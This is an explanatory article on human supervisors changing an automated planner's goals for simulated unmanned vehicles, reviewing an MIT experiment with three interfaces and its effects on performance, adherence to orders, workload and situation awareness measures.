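# Human supervisors' control over an autonomous system's goals and its effects on situation awareness

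## What are goal control and situation awareness?

Goal control is a supervisor's ability to change an automated planner's goals during an operation. Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Both are relevant to jobs where one person oversees several machines that mostly run themselves.

A supervisor might oversee four unmanned vehicles: two search aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. Nobody steers them, because software called a planner assigns their tasks and routes. It determines, for example, which vehicle searches the southern coast, which follows a suspicious ship and which returns for fuel. The supervisor's initial orders are to search as much of the area as possible, but ten minutes later a text message arrives with new orders not to lose any target already found. The planner has no access to that message,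 so it keeps producing plans that suit the old orders. The supervisor can override the vehicles one by one or reject the planner's proposals until an acceptable one appears. With goal control, the supervisor can also raise the importance of tracking in the planner's calculation, and the planner then works out new tasks and routes.

In supervisory control, a person directs and monitors automation instead of doing the work by hand. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes five supervisor roles, taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: planning a course of action before switching the automation on, instructing it, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the outcome. According to the paper, how much a person has to monitor and intervene depends on how good the planning and instruction were. Even good instructions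 no longer fit when orders change partway through. Goal control lets the supervisor give the automated planner new instructions without taking over its work.

Much of the research comes from the military and is motivated by staffing needs. Each unmanned vehicle has typically needed several operators, often more than a comparable crewed vehicle (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012, *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*). The US Department of Defense has wanted one person to supervise several vehicles instead. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems and expected that the supervisor's attention would also shift, from vehicles and sensors to the goals, tasks and status of whole missions.

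### How a planner ranks plans

A planner of this sort scores candidate plans and looks for the one with the highest score. The formula for the score is the objective function, and its simplest form is a weighted sum:

J = w1·q1 + w2·q2 + ... + wn·qn

J is the plan's score. Each q is a quantity that the software can estimate for the plan, such as the share of the area that the vehicles would search. The quantities are expressed without units so that different kinds can be added together. Each w is a weight that sets how much its quantity counts.

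To illustrate the weights with an invented example, let q1 be the share of unsearched area that a plan covers and q2 the share of known targets that it keeps in view. Plan A sends most of the vehicles out to search, so its q1 is 0.80 and its q2 is 0.30. Plan B keeps them near the targets, so its q1 is 0.40 and its q2 is 0.90. A high-priority quantity gets a weight of 1.0 and a low-priority one gets 0.05, the main values that Clare and colleagues used in their planner.

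| Priority | w1 (area) | w2 (tracking) | J for plan A | J for plan B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.815 | 0.445 | A |
| Tracking | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.340 | 0.920 | B |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.100 | 1.300 | B |

The plans, vehicles and map are the same in every row, so the change in weights alone reverses the ranking. The ranking depends on the ratio between the weights, so multiplying both by ten does not change it. Plan A wins whenever w1 is more than one and a half times w2. Giving both quantities full weight still favors plan B, because its lead on tracking (0.60) is larger than plan A's lead on area (0.40).

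Plan C is a compromise, with 0.65 for area and 0.70 for tracking. It ranks second when the only priority is area (0.685) or tracking (0.733), but first when both count fully (1.35). A supervisor who could name only one priority at a time would never see plan C ranked first.

Designers normally fix both the quantities and the weights before anyone uses the planner. Researchers call such planners brittle because they account only for the measurable quantities that their designers judged critical, and perform poorly when something else starts to matter. The planner that Clare and colleagues started from rewarded plans for the number of tasks assigned, weighted by priority, and for short switching times between vehicles. Its formula had no term for fuel, so it could not act on an order to save fuel. They also cite Howe and colleagues, who built a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control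 network and argued that it is hard to write down a person's complete objective function in advance, since people's evaluations are probably nonlinear and the algorithm lacks some of the information it would need. Adjustable weights only partly ease this problem, because the supervisor can change how much a listed quantity counts but cannot add one that the designers left out.

Planners are also opaque, because the operator sees the top-ranked plan but not how the planner compared it with the alternatives. Clare and colleagues report that when Hanson and colleagues paired operators with a scheduling algorithm for several unmanned aircraft, the operators wanted to better understand its recommendations, and they thought about routes more in terms of overall goals and tactics than numerical optimisation. Goal control may therefore add some transparency, meaning how far the operator can see what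 the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. For example, an operator who has just put tracking first has one good explanation for why an aircraft turned back. But the weights do not explain everything, since a vehicle may sit idle because of a fuel limit or an arrival time that the screen does not show.

### Other ways to intervene

A supervisor can redirect automation without touching its objective function, and it is easy to run the different interventions together.

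| What the supervisor does | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a weight | The ranking of every plan from then on | Makes tracking count for more than searching |
| Edits a plan | One plan | Adds an unassigned task to the proposed schedule |
| Changes a constraint | Which plans the planner may consider at all | Forbids strikes, or allows a smaller fuel reserve |
| Commands a vehicle | One vehicle's task or route | Sends the second aircraft after the ship |
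| Approves or rejects a plan | Whether a finished plan takes effect | Turns down a plan that leaves a target unwatched |

Operators can edit a schedule in collaboration with the planner. In the simulator that Clare and colleagues used, the operator could drag an unassigned task into the proposed schedule, and the planner would compute a new schedule that included the task if the vehicles could carry it out. The display showed this schedule beside the current one and the planner's own proposal, so the operator could see the effects of the change before committing to it. But such an edit doesn't change the objective function, so the planner's next proposal follows the old priorities again.

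Approving plans gives a supervisor less control than setting goals. On the ten-level scale of automation that Chen and colleagues reproduce, at level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At both levels, the supervisor can stop a plan but cannot tell the planner what a better one would look like.

The difference between a weight and a constraint matters most when an order forbids something. A low weight makes an outcome nearly worthless to the planner without ruling it out. If destroying hostile targets had a weight of 0.05, a plan that included a strike would still score slightly higher than the same plan without one, and the planner might assign the strike to an armed aircraft that had no more valuable task. Clare and colleagues gave this quantity alone a weight of 0 when the operator had not selected it,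 so that the planner would not schedule strikes without permission.

Clare and colleagues use "goal-based" broadly to describe their whole scheme, because no operator could assign a task directly to a single vehicle and everyone worked through tasks and overall plans. Goal control in the narrower sense means changing how the planner scores its inputs, which only some of the operators in their experiment could do. Creating a new search task changes the inputs themselves, so it isn't goal control in this sense.

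### What situation awareness means

The standard definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher who divided it into three levels in 1988. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report by a committee she chaired, still uses her wording. Level 1 is "the perception of the elements in the environment" within some span of time and space, level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

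Perception is noticing at the console that a ship has changed course. Comprehension is working out from the turn that the ship cannot be the scheduled ferry. Projection is expecting the ship to leave the nearest aircraft's sensor range in about four minutes.

The supervisor has to keep track of more than the ships and the coastline. The National Academies committee holds that people also need to be aware of the automated system itself, including its status, its current and projected performance, and the information it has. A supervisor may know where every ship is but not why one aircraft is circling. Goal control could plausibly improve awareness of the planner and do little for awareness of the ships, or the reverse, so an experiment's results could depend a good deal on which of them the experimenter asks about.

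*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews that together cover more than 477 studies. All 14 refer to Endsley's three levels, yet the field has no universally accepted operational definition of situation awareness. One critic quoted in the paper thinks the term is "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Others describe a continuous loop in which people's expectations guide what they look for, and what they find revises those expectations. Another group locates awareness in the whole system of people, tools and displays. Endsley's account works well enough for one person at one console, mainly because an experimenter can turn each level into a question with a right answer.

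Situation awareness is also distinct from performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between awareness and task performance. A capable planner can compensate for a supervisor who has lost track of the situation, and an alert supervisor can still fail because the vehicles are slow. Moens and colleagues therefore reject inferring awareness from performance scores.

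### How researchers measure it

The best-supported method for measuring situation awareness is the freeze probe. The experimenter stops the simulation at unpredictable moments, hides the displays and asks the participant questions, such as where the armed aircraft is, what the unknown ship is doing or which vehicle will need fuel next. The experimenter then compares the answers with those of experts who know the full situation. The usual version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT detected a difference in awareness between conditions in 85.5% of the 152 studies where researchers had reason to expect one, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used the technique as intended.

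SAGAT's main weakness is that it requires pausing the task, which nobody can do in a real mission. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, give this as a reason to try brain measurements instead. Some researchers also suspect that the questions prompt people to remember things they would otherwise have forgotten. According to Moens and colleagues, none of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT harmed performance or raised workload, but whether it alters awareness itself is still an open question.

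The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) uses real-time probes, asking questions one at a time without pausing the task. The experimenter records the accuracy of each answer and the time it took. The displays stay visible, so a participant can look the answer up. A participant can also put a question off until a quieter moment, so workload can affect the score. Moens and colleagues report a sensitivity of only 64% for SPAM, and in 6 of 15 studies the questions had a negative effect on performance or workload. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compares SAGAT and SPAM directly. Endsley devised SAGAT, and Moens and colleagues see a possible problem of independence because the evidence for SAGAT comes from so few reviews, although those reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many different researchers.

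Self-rating is easier to administer than either kind of probe. After the trial, participants fill in a scale, most often the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). But people who missed something usually do not know that they missed it. Most of the studies that Moens and colleagues describe found no significant correlation between SART and the probes, and SART scores seem to vary with confidence and workload instead. People may also rate their awareness higher simply because they did well at the task.

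Researchers still use SART when a freeze would disrupt the task too much. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people watch for hazards around simulated self-driving cars and drones in trials too brief to interrupt. Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher for drones than for cars. Wang and colleagues interpret the consistent link between workload and SART's demand ratings as a sign of a stable mechanism. But some of that link may come from overlap between the questionnaires. The paper cites a factor analysis in which SART's ratings of demand and of attention supplied clustered with ratings of mental effort, while its ratings of understanding did not.

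Clare and colleagues sent their operators questions by text message during the mission, so one of their awareness measures is closest to the real-time probe.

### Workload and spare capacity

Workload is the demand that a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. Wang and colleagues follow a theory in which workload and situation awareness draw on the same attention, so an interface that improves awareness by giving the supervisor more to do may bring no overall benefit.

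Researchers can ask people how hard they worked. A common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, covers mental demand, time pressure and effort, among other things. Researchers can also measure utilisation, the share of mission time in which the operator is busy with recorded tasks. An operator who is busy for nine minutes of a 20-minute mission has a utilisation of 45%. Clare and colleagues counted operators as busy while they created search tasks, identified targets, approved weapon launches, used the chat window or revised the schedule. This measure excludes time spent watching the map or thinking hard, so two supervisors with the same utilisation may be under very different strain.

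A secondary task can indicate how much spare capacity a participant has, which utilisation does not measure. The experimenter gives the participant an extra task, such as answering a message, and times the response. If capacity is limited and the main task takes most of it, the participant responds more slowly. A faster response under one interface than under another therefore suggests that the first interface leaves more capacity free.

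The inference holds only if participants prioritize the main task. Someone who abandons the mission to answer messages will appear to have a low workload. The two tasks must also compete for the same resources. Work by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, which Wang and colleagues cite, suggests that tasks interfere less when they use different senses, so a supervisor might answer a spoken question easily even while their eyes are fully occupied.

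When the extra task is a question about the mission, a quick answer can also be interpreted in two ways. It is evidence of awareness under SPAM, but of spare capacity under secondary-task logic. Clare and colleagues used the accuracy of chat answers to measure awareness and their speed to measure workload. This division is sensible but imperfect, because a supervisor who already knows how many ships are in the south-east can answer quickly without looking anything up, however busy the rest of the mission is.

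## How was control over a planner's goals tested?

The main experiment on goal control took place at MIT. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) describes it most fully. This thesis and the 2012 article by Clare and colleagues report on the same 30 participants, so they count as one piece of evidence. The idea for the experiment came from an earlier study on the same simulator, in which participants supervised a planner whose goals they could not change.

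### The replanning study

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested how often a planner should prompt its supervisor to look at a new plan. According to *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, each of 31 participants supervised four simulated vehicles for three ten-minute sessions, with a prompt every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The planner could generate a new plan about every ten seconds, but the software held plans back until the next prompt was due. Participants could accept, reject or try to modify a plan, and could also replan without waiting for a prompt.

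Rapid replanning raised workload and lowered the performance of the whole system. Participants caused some of this themselves by ignoring the prompts and replanning rapidly. Only nine people followed the prompts as instructed. They performed better than the other 22, and they still changed about a third of the planner's schedules. But participants chose whether to follow the prompts, so the difference in performance may partly reflect other differences between the groups, such as the nine having more video-game experience than average.

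In surveys after each session, about 35% of participants were frustrated with the planner. According to Clare, some did not understand what it was doing, and a few wanted to change how it worked. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do", and another described a clash between what they wanted the aircraft to do and what the algorithm decided. These comments show that some participants noticed a mismatch, but not that it caused the high workload or poor performance, because the experimenters varied only the timing of the prompts.

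Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) tested one of the MIT group's two remedies in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*. They gave 29 people a dial for setting the interval between the planner's prompts, from one second to six minutes. People used the dial in 62% of sessions but tended to stay near the interval they started with, and sessions that started with frequent prompts still went worse. The dial let supervisors control how often the planner prompted them but did not change its goals.

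The other remedy was goal control. Clare expected it to spare supervisors from making the same corrections to one proposal after another, so that replanning would take fewer steps. He therefore formed six hypotheses, predicting better overall performance, greater efficiency, closer adherence to orders, lower workload, less time spent replanning and more satisfied operators. He also suggested that goal control might help people maintain situation awareness, which he measured. None of the hypotheses concerned awareness, so those results are more exploratory than the rest.

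### The simulated mission

Each operator supervised a fixed-wing search aircraft, a search helicopter, an unmanned boat and an armed aircraft. The simulator could also run real small vehicles, but this experiment used only simulated ones. The area contained ten targets, either tanks on land or boats on the water, all hidden at the start. They moved along preset routes at about 5% of the armed aircraft's cruising speed.

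When a vehicle's sensor picked up a target, the software alerted the operator, who looked at the sensor image, labelled the target hostile, friendly or unknown, and gave it a low, medium or high priority. Three targets were hostile, three were friendly and four were unknown. The operator later learned from text messages that two of the unknown targets were hostile and two were friendly, and had to find them on the map and change their labels. The sensors detected every target in range and raised no false alarms.

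The vehicles left a known target to do other work and returned before its position became too uncertain. If they stayed away too long, the software counted the target as lost and the vehicles had to search for it again. A hostile target remained under surveillance until the armed aircraft destroyed it, and each launch needed the operator's approval. Identifying targets and approving launches were the only jobs the automation could not do at all. Operators could also draw search tasks on the map to send vehicles to particular places.

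### How tasks reached the vehicles

The planning software had two layers. A planner at the ground station proposed a list of tasks, and the operator decided whether to approve it. The vehicles then divided the approved tasks among themselves by bidding, using the consensus-based bundle algorithm.

The algorithm alternates between two phases. In the first, each vehicle selects the set of tasks that would add most to its plan's score, and bids for each task the amount that task would add. In the second, neighbouring vehicles exchange bids and each task goes to the highest bidder. A vehicle that loses a task selects again, and the phases repeat until no task is assigned to more than one vehicle.

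In an invented example, a ship needs tracking. The task would raise the helicopter's plan score from 1.5 to 2.1, so the helicopter bids 0.6. It would raise the fixed-wing aircraft's plan score from 2.0 to 2.4, so that aircraft bids 0.4. The helicopter gets the task even though its plan has the lower total, because the bids reflect only the improvement. The vehicles need to exchange bids but not their full plans. Cummings and colleagues report that the software could plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in under a second. Each vehicle gets a sequence of tasks instead of just its next one.

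Vehicles could later swap tasks without asking the operator, so an operator who had just approved a plan knew which tasks were in it but could not be sure which vehicle would do each one.

### The map and the comparison screen

Operators spent most of the mission looking at a map with icons for the vehicles, targets and search tasks. Next to the map, they had a timeline, a chat window for orders and questions, and a graph comparing the current plan's score with the score the planner predicted for a new one. When a new plan scored at least 5% higher, a button marked "Replan" flashed green and a sound played. The planner calculated these scores with its own objective function, so an operator whose planner had the wrong priorities could get an alert for a plan that was worse for the mission.

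Operators could press the button at any time to open a screen for comparing schedules. Three coloured shapes represented the current, proposed and edited schedules, and a fuller shape meant a better schedule. A grid at the top of each shape showed how much of the area the vehicles would search, and bars below it showed what percentage of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would carry out.

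If the vehicles could not fit in a task that the operator had added, the task dropped back out of the edited schedule. The cause might be fuel, time or a higher-priority task, but the screen did not show which. Clare recommended adding an explanation, since several participants had asked for one.

The controls for changing the planner's goals were on this comparison screen. Operators had to leave the map to use them, so setting goals took their attention away from the vehicles and targets.

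### Five quantities and three interfaces

For the experiment, the MIT group wrote a new objective function with five quantities.

| Quantity | What a high value means | Weight when selected | Weight when not selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area coverage | The vehicles explore as much unsearched area as possible | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Search and loiter tasks | The plan includes more of the tasks that the operator created | 1.0 | 0.05 |
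| Target tracking | The plan includes more of the known targets | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Hostile destruction | The plan includes strikes on more of the eligible hostile targets | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fuel efficiency | The vehicles travel more slowly and refuel less often | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Some of these quantities conflict. When area coverage was the priority, the vehicles ignored the operator's own search tasks and stopped actively tracking known targets. Prioritizing fuel efficiency slowed the vehicles. At full speed, an aircraft in the simulation flew 1.6 times as fast as at cruising speed but burned fuel 2.5 times as quickly, so a full tank took it only 64% as far. A vehicle could strike a hostile target only while another vehicle was tracking it.

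Operators could only switch each quantity on or off. Clare's reason was that people who start from a given number tend to adjust it too little, so a slider that started at 0.5 might have stayed near 0.5 whatever the orders were. The drawback was that operators could not weight one selected quantity more heavily than another.

Quantities with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the planner's choice, because a large difference between plans on one quantity can outweigh a small difference on another. This may be why three of the 20 people who could change the weights said the planner seemed to favor some selected quantities over others. Clare suggested that the planner's design or its imperfect performance might be responsible.

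The experiment compared three interfaces:

- With the **fixed-objective interface** ("None" in the thesis), operators could not change the objective function.
- With the **single-objective interface** ("Radio"), operators selected one of the five quantities at a time, and selecting another cancelled the first.
- With the **multi-objective interface** ("Checkbox"), operators selected any combination of the five.

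The single-objective interface had five possible settings, while the multi-objective interface had 31, not counting the one with nothing selected. The rest of the comparison screen was the same, including the option to drag tasks into the schedule.

### Participants and missions

The 30 participants were students and researchers recruited at MIT, 21 men and 9 women with an average age of 21. Eighteen were undergraduates, and only one had any military experience. Clare recruited from the general population because nobody did this job yet, so there were no experts. That is fair for a first test, but MIT students and researchers may have found the idea of weighting an objective function unusually easy.

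Ten people used each of the three interfaces, and nobody used more than one. Participants therefore had to learn only one set of controls, and practice with one interface could not affect results on another. However, comparing interfaces meant comparing different groups of people, and a few unusually skilled participants could shift the average of a group of ten. Participants also could not say which interface they preferred, since each had seen only one.

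Training consisted of a slide tutorial, a 15-minute practice mission with the experimenter's help, and a five-question test. Participants who failed could review the slides and take another version of the test, and everyone passed by the second attempt. Participants earned $10 an hour, and the best performer received a $100 gift card.

Each person then supervised two 20-minute missions. The rules of engagement, the orders that stated current priorities and forbidden actions, stayed constant in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other. Half the value of goal control should come from following such orders, so the table compares them with what each interface allowed. Its settings are derived from the definitions of the five quantities and don't record what participants chose.

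| Mission and time | Orders | Closest single-objective setting | Closest multi-objective setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant orders, all 20 minutes | Track all found targets and destroy all hostile ones | Tracking or destruction, in turn | Tracking and destruction |
| Changing orders, start | Cover as much area as possible; tracking is low priority; destroy nothing | Area coverage | Area coverage |
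| Changing orders, 5 minutes | Search the south-east and south-west; then track known targets; destroy nothing | Search tasks | Search tasks and tracking |
| Changing orders, 10 minutes | Track all targets closely; then save fuel; then destroy hostile targets | Tracking | Tracking, fuel and destruction |
| Changing orders, 15 minutes | Destroy all hostile targets | Destruction | Destruction, perhaps with tracking |

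The multi-objective interface may have had a greater advantage under constant orders than under changing ones, because the constant orders involved two quantities at once for the full 20 minutes. In the changing mission, the first order involved only one quantity and the last involved mainly one, so the single-objective interface was nearly as suitable for about half of that mission.

Participants took the two missions in a balanced order, so practice should not have favored either. But the missions used different target locations and routes. Clare designed them to be equally difficult but acknowledged that they might not have been. Different results in the two missions could therefore come from the maps as well as from the changing orders.

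### What the researchers measured

The simulator recorded the operators' actions, and participants filled in a survey after each mission.

| Outcome | Measures |
|---|---|
| Mission performance | Area covered, targets found, share of time that targets were tracked, hostile targets destroyed |
| Efficiency | Time taken to find targets and to destroy hostile ones |
| Adherence to changing orders | Forbidden strikes; area covered and targets found in the first 5 minutes; tracking from minute 10 to minute 15 |
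| Workload | Utilisation; time spent on the comparison screen |
| Spare capacity | Time taken to answer chat questions and to create a search task on request |
| Situation awareness | Accuracy of chat answers; share of the unknown targets found that the operator relabelled correctly |
| Self-ratings | Workload, performance, confidence and satisfaction with the plans, each from 1 to 5 |

In the mission with changing orders, the researchers timed each operator's responses to two chat questions, at 235 and 1,104 seconds, and two requests to create search tasks, at 300 and 725 seconds. Four responses are a small sample of a person's attention over 20 minutes. An operator who happened to be on the comparison screen at 235 seconds would look slow, whatever their average workload.

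To relabel a target, the operator had to read the message, match the location to a target on the map, understand what the information meant and change the label. These steps make relabelling a more realistic test of awareness than a quiz question. But an operator who understood the message but was too busy to act would get the same score as one who never read it. Relabelling also measures awareness of the targets, not of the planner.

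The adherence measures covered only part of the orders. From minute 10 to minute 15, the researchers measured tracking, the top priority, but not fuel use, so an operator could ignore the order to save fuel without lowering their adherence score.

### The order at ten minutes

The order that arrived at ten minutes was the hardest to enter into any of the interfaces. It ranked three goals: tracking all targets without losing any, then saving fuel, then destroying hostile targets.

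With the single-objective interface, the operator could express only the top priority. Selecting tracking gave it a weight of 1.0 and left fuel at 0.05, so the vehicles would travel at close to full speed. Hostile destruction had a weight of 0, so the planner would schedule no strikes, although the order now permitted them. To destroy a hostile target, the operator had to open the comparison screen, select destruction, approve a plan and later switch back to tracking. Until then, tracking had a weight of only 0.05, which went against the top priority and could make hostile targets ineligible for a strike.

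With the multi-objective interface, the operator could select all three goals but could not rank them. Two invented plans that schedule the same strikes illustrate the problem. Plan D tracks every known target but uses a lot of fuel, so it scores 1.00 for tracking and 0.30 for fuel. Plan E gives up tracking one target in five and saves fuel, so it scores 0.80 for tracking and 0.70 for fuel. With both weights at 1.0, plan E totals 1.50 and plan D totals 1.30, so the planner would recommend losing a target to save fuel, the reverse of what the order required.

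The operator could correct this by deselecting fuel, which would lower its weight to 0.05 and give plan D a score of 1.015 against 0.835 for plan E. Leaving out a lower priority was a crude way to protect a higher one. It worked only if the operator noticed the bad trade, either from the proposed schedule or from a vehicle leaving its target.

With the fixed-objective interface, the operator could not express any of the three goals through the objective function. The operator could protect tracking indirectly, such as by raising the priority of individual targets or dragging tracking tasks into the schedule, and the planner already scheduled strikes by default. But the operator could not request lower fuel use, because the objective function did not include speed or fuel.

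### Why the fixed interface was not a locked version of the others

The fixed-objective group used the simulator's original objective function, based on task assignments and switching times, while the other two groups used the new function with five quantities. The fixed and adjustable groups therefore differed in both the operators' control and the function itself. If the new function produced better plans, operators using it might have had fewer problems to fix and more attention to spare, even without using the controls.

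A locked version of the new formula would have separated the two. In the mission with constant orders, for instance, the experimenters could have fixed tracking and destruction at 1.0 and everything else at its lower weight. Any remaining difference from the multi-objective group would then have come from control over the goals. In his recommendations, Clare left open whether participants had merely set the weights better than the original designers.

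Only the fixed-objective group had extra work with strikes. The original function scheduled strikes throughout, including the first ten minutes of the changing mission, when the orders forbade them. Operators in this group had to refuse each forbidden strike when an approval window appeared, and the only button for refusing also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. They then had to remember to change the label back once the orders permitted strikes. This extra work came more from the design of the approval window than from the lack of goal control.

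Clare also conceded that comparing the groups on how well they followed changing orders may be unfair, since a planner with fixed goals cannot adapt to new orders. Comparing the single-objective and multi-objective interfaces avoids these problems because both groups used the same five quantities, weights and rule about strikes. They differed only in whether operators could select more than one quantity at a time.

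## Did goal control improve the mission and adherence to its rules?

Clare predicted that operators who could change the planner's goals would achieve better performance with the vehicles. Some averages fit this prediction, but none of the four mission totals differed significantly between the interfaces. A difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05).

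| Mission | Measure | Fixed-objective | Single-objective | Multi-objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant orders | Area covered | 60.6% | 62.0% | 64.3% |
| | Targets found | 72% | 87% | 84% |
| | Time targets were tracked | 89.5% | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| | Hostile targets destroyed, of 5 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Changing orders | Area covered | 59.5% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| | Targets found | 90% | 91% | 89% |
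| | Time targets were tracked | 87.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| | Hostile targets destroyed, of 5 | not compared | 3.2 | 3.9 |

The interface had no statistically significant effect on area (p = 0.71), targets found (p = 0.17) or tracking (p = 0.16). Its effect on hostile targets destroyed was also not significant under either constant orders (p = 0.16) or changing ones (p = 0.11). Clare left the fixed-objective group out of that last comparison because refusing a strike had reset the target's label to unknown.

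The largest gap in the table is in targets found under constant orders. Clare's test pooled both missions, but in the changing mission every group found about nine targets in ten, which left little room for a difference. Under constant orders alone, the single-objective group leads the fixed-objective group by 15 percentage points. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, of roughly 5 to 25 points. The multi-objective group leads by 12 points, with an interval from about −1 to 25. Picking out the biggest gap after seeing the results exaggerates it, so this gap justifies repeating the comparison but does not establish a difference between the groups.

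Another oddity is that the gap appeared in the mission where the orders never changed, although goal control was supposed to help most when they did. The fixed-objective group's share of targets found was 18 percentage points higher in the changing mission than in the constant one, while the other two groups' shares were only 4 and 5 points higher. Different target locations in the two missions, which Clare considered, would explain this pattern more simply than Clare's other suggestion, that new orders clarified operators' own priorities, which they then passed on to the planner. The fixed-objective group gained most but had no controls for passing priorities on.

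### What a non-significant result leaves open

Clare and colleagues wrote that operators "generally achieved the same level of performance" with all three interfaces, but the data do not support so strong a statement. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995), Altman and Bland described misreading non-significant results as a bigger problem than overrating significant ones. Their *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004) gives the example of a trial that had declared adenoid surgery ineffective against ear infections, although its confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

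The MIT results have the same problem. Under constant orders, the multi-objective group covered 3.7 points more area than the fixed-objective group. The interval runs from about 6 points less to 14 points more, and a difference at either end would matter to someone choosing an interface.

With two groups of ten, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in area covered on one mission if the true difference were about 14 points, or 1.3 times the typical spread between individuals. It would miss a difference of half the typical spread about four times in five.

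To show that two interfaces are equally good, researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would still be unimportant, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference fits inside that margin. *Establishing Equivalence or Non Inferiority in Clinical Trials* warns that treating a non-significant result from an ordinary test as proof of equivalence carries a risk of up to 95% of missing a relevant difference. Clare set no such margin, because the aim was to find an improvement.

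The similar totals may still have a real cause, because the planner routed the vehicles under all three interfaces. Routing four vehicles over a large area is largely a matter of precise and rapid calculation. In a related MIT experiment, Cummings and colleagues found that human help did not significantly improve tasks that needed this kind of calculation.

### An early lead for the single-objective interface

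The changing mission began with an order to cover as much area as possible. In the first five minutes, the single-objective operators found an average of 7.0 targets, compared with 5.8 for the fixed-objective group and 5.9 for the multi-objective group (overall p = 0.02).

Clare reports p-values of 0.012 against the fixed-objective group and 0.02 against the multi-objective group. Clare labels these Tukey comparisons, which correct for comparing three groups with one another, but the values match uncorrected tests. Applying the correction to the published figures gives about 0.03 and 0.05. The lead over the multi-objective group is therefore borderline, even before correcting for the many other outcomes Clare tested.

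According to Clare, the single-objective interface probably suited the order because it focused the planner on one goal and spared operators several mental steps. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a multi-objective operator could select area coverage alone and give the planner the same weights. If the lead is real, it must come from how operators used the controls. Perhaps some multi-objective operators also selected tracking, which would have drawn vehicles away from the search. In that case, the restriction helped by stopping operators from selecting too many goals at once. However, vehicles devoted entirely to searching should have covered more area, and the area covered in those five minutes did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.69).

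Clare also scored how quickly operators found targets over the whole mission. The single-objective group scored significantly higher than the fixed-objective group, but not significantly higher than the multi-objective group. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and all the averages were above 0.93, which makes the difference look small. Under constant orders, the averages of 0.957 and 0.938 correspond very roughly to finding a target after seven and a half minutes with the single-objective interface and after nine minutes with the fixed-objective one. In these times, a target that nobody found counts as taking the full 20 minutes.

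In the changing mission, operators in the multi-objective group destroyed 3.9 of the five hostile targets, compared with 3.2 in the single-objective group, and tended to do so sooner after identifying them (p = 0.052). They could keep tracking and destruction selected together, and strikes depended on tracking. An interface that allows one goal at a time may suit an order with one goal but hinder operators when an order has several, though the evidence that it hinders them falls just short of significance.

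### The forbidden strikes

Three of the ten single-objective operators destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes of the changing mission, when the orders forbade it, but nobody in the other two groups did.

A single accidental click could not launch a strike during this period. The operator had to have hostile destruction selected as an objective, accept a plan that included the strike, and then approve the launch in the approval window. The training had covered how to set the objectives so that the planner would not schedule strikes during this period.

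The fixed-objective operators, whose planner scheduled strikes regardless of the orders, faced the same window. All ten refused a strike at least once during the changing mission, and nine refused at least twice, for a total of at least 19 refusals. None of them approved a forbidden strike. Operators using the two adjustable interfaces refused only once across all their missions.

So the approval window worked well as a safeguard against strikes the planner had come up with, but less well against strikes that resulted from the operator's own settings. One plausible reason is that operators who have just made destruction the top priority expect the window and treat it as a confirmation, whereas a strike nobody requested prompts them to think about the orders. The experiment did not test this, and neither publication describes what the three operators did just before their strikes.

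Clare listed inexperience, insufficient training, poor design and the large number of goal changes as possible causes. In the conclusions of the 2012 article, Clare and colleagues wrote that the likely cause was the extensive interaction that the single-objective interface required. Misunderstanding the orders seems less likely, because 97% of participants said in the final survey that they had understood the changes in the orders and how to carry them out with the system. If that means 29 of the 30, at least two of the three operators who broke the rule said they had understood it.

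Neither publication tests whether the difference could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test does this by calculating how often all three violations would occur in the single-objective group if the interface made no difference. Comparing that group with the multi-objective group alone gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.21, and comparing it with the other two groups combined gives about 0.03.

The comparison with the multi-objective group is fairer because only the interface differed, and chance is a reasonable explanation for its result. Combining the other groups adds people but also includes the fixed-objective operators, whose planner worked differently. The counts are too small to estimate a rate precisely. Three in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and none in ten with a rate as high as 31%.

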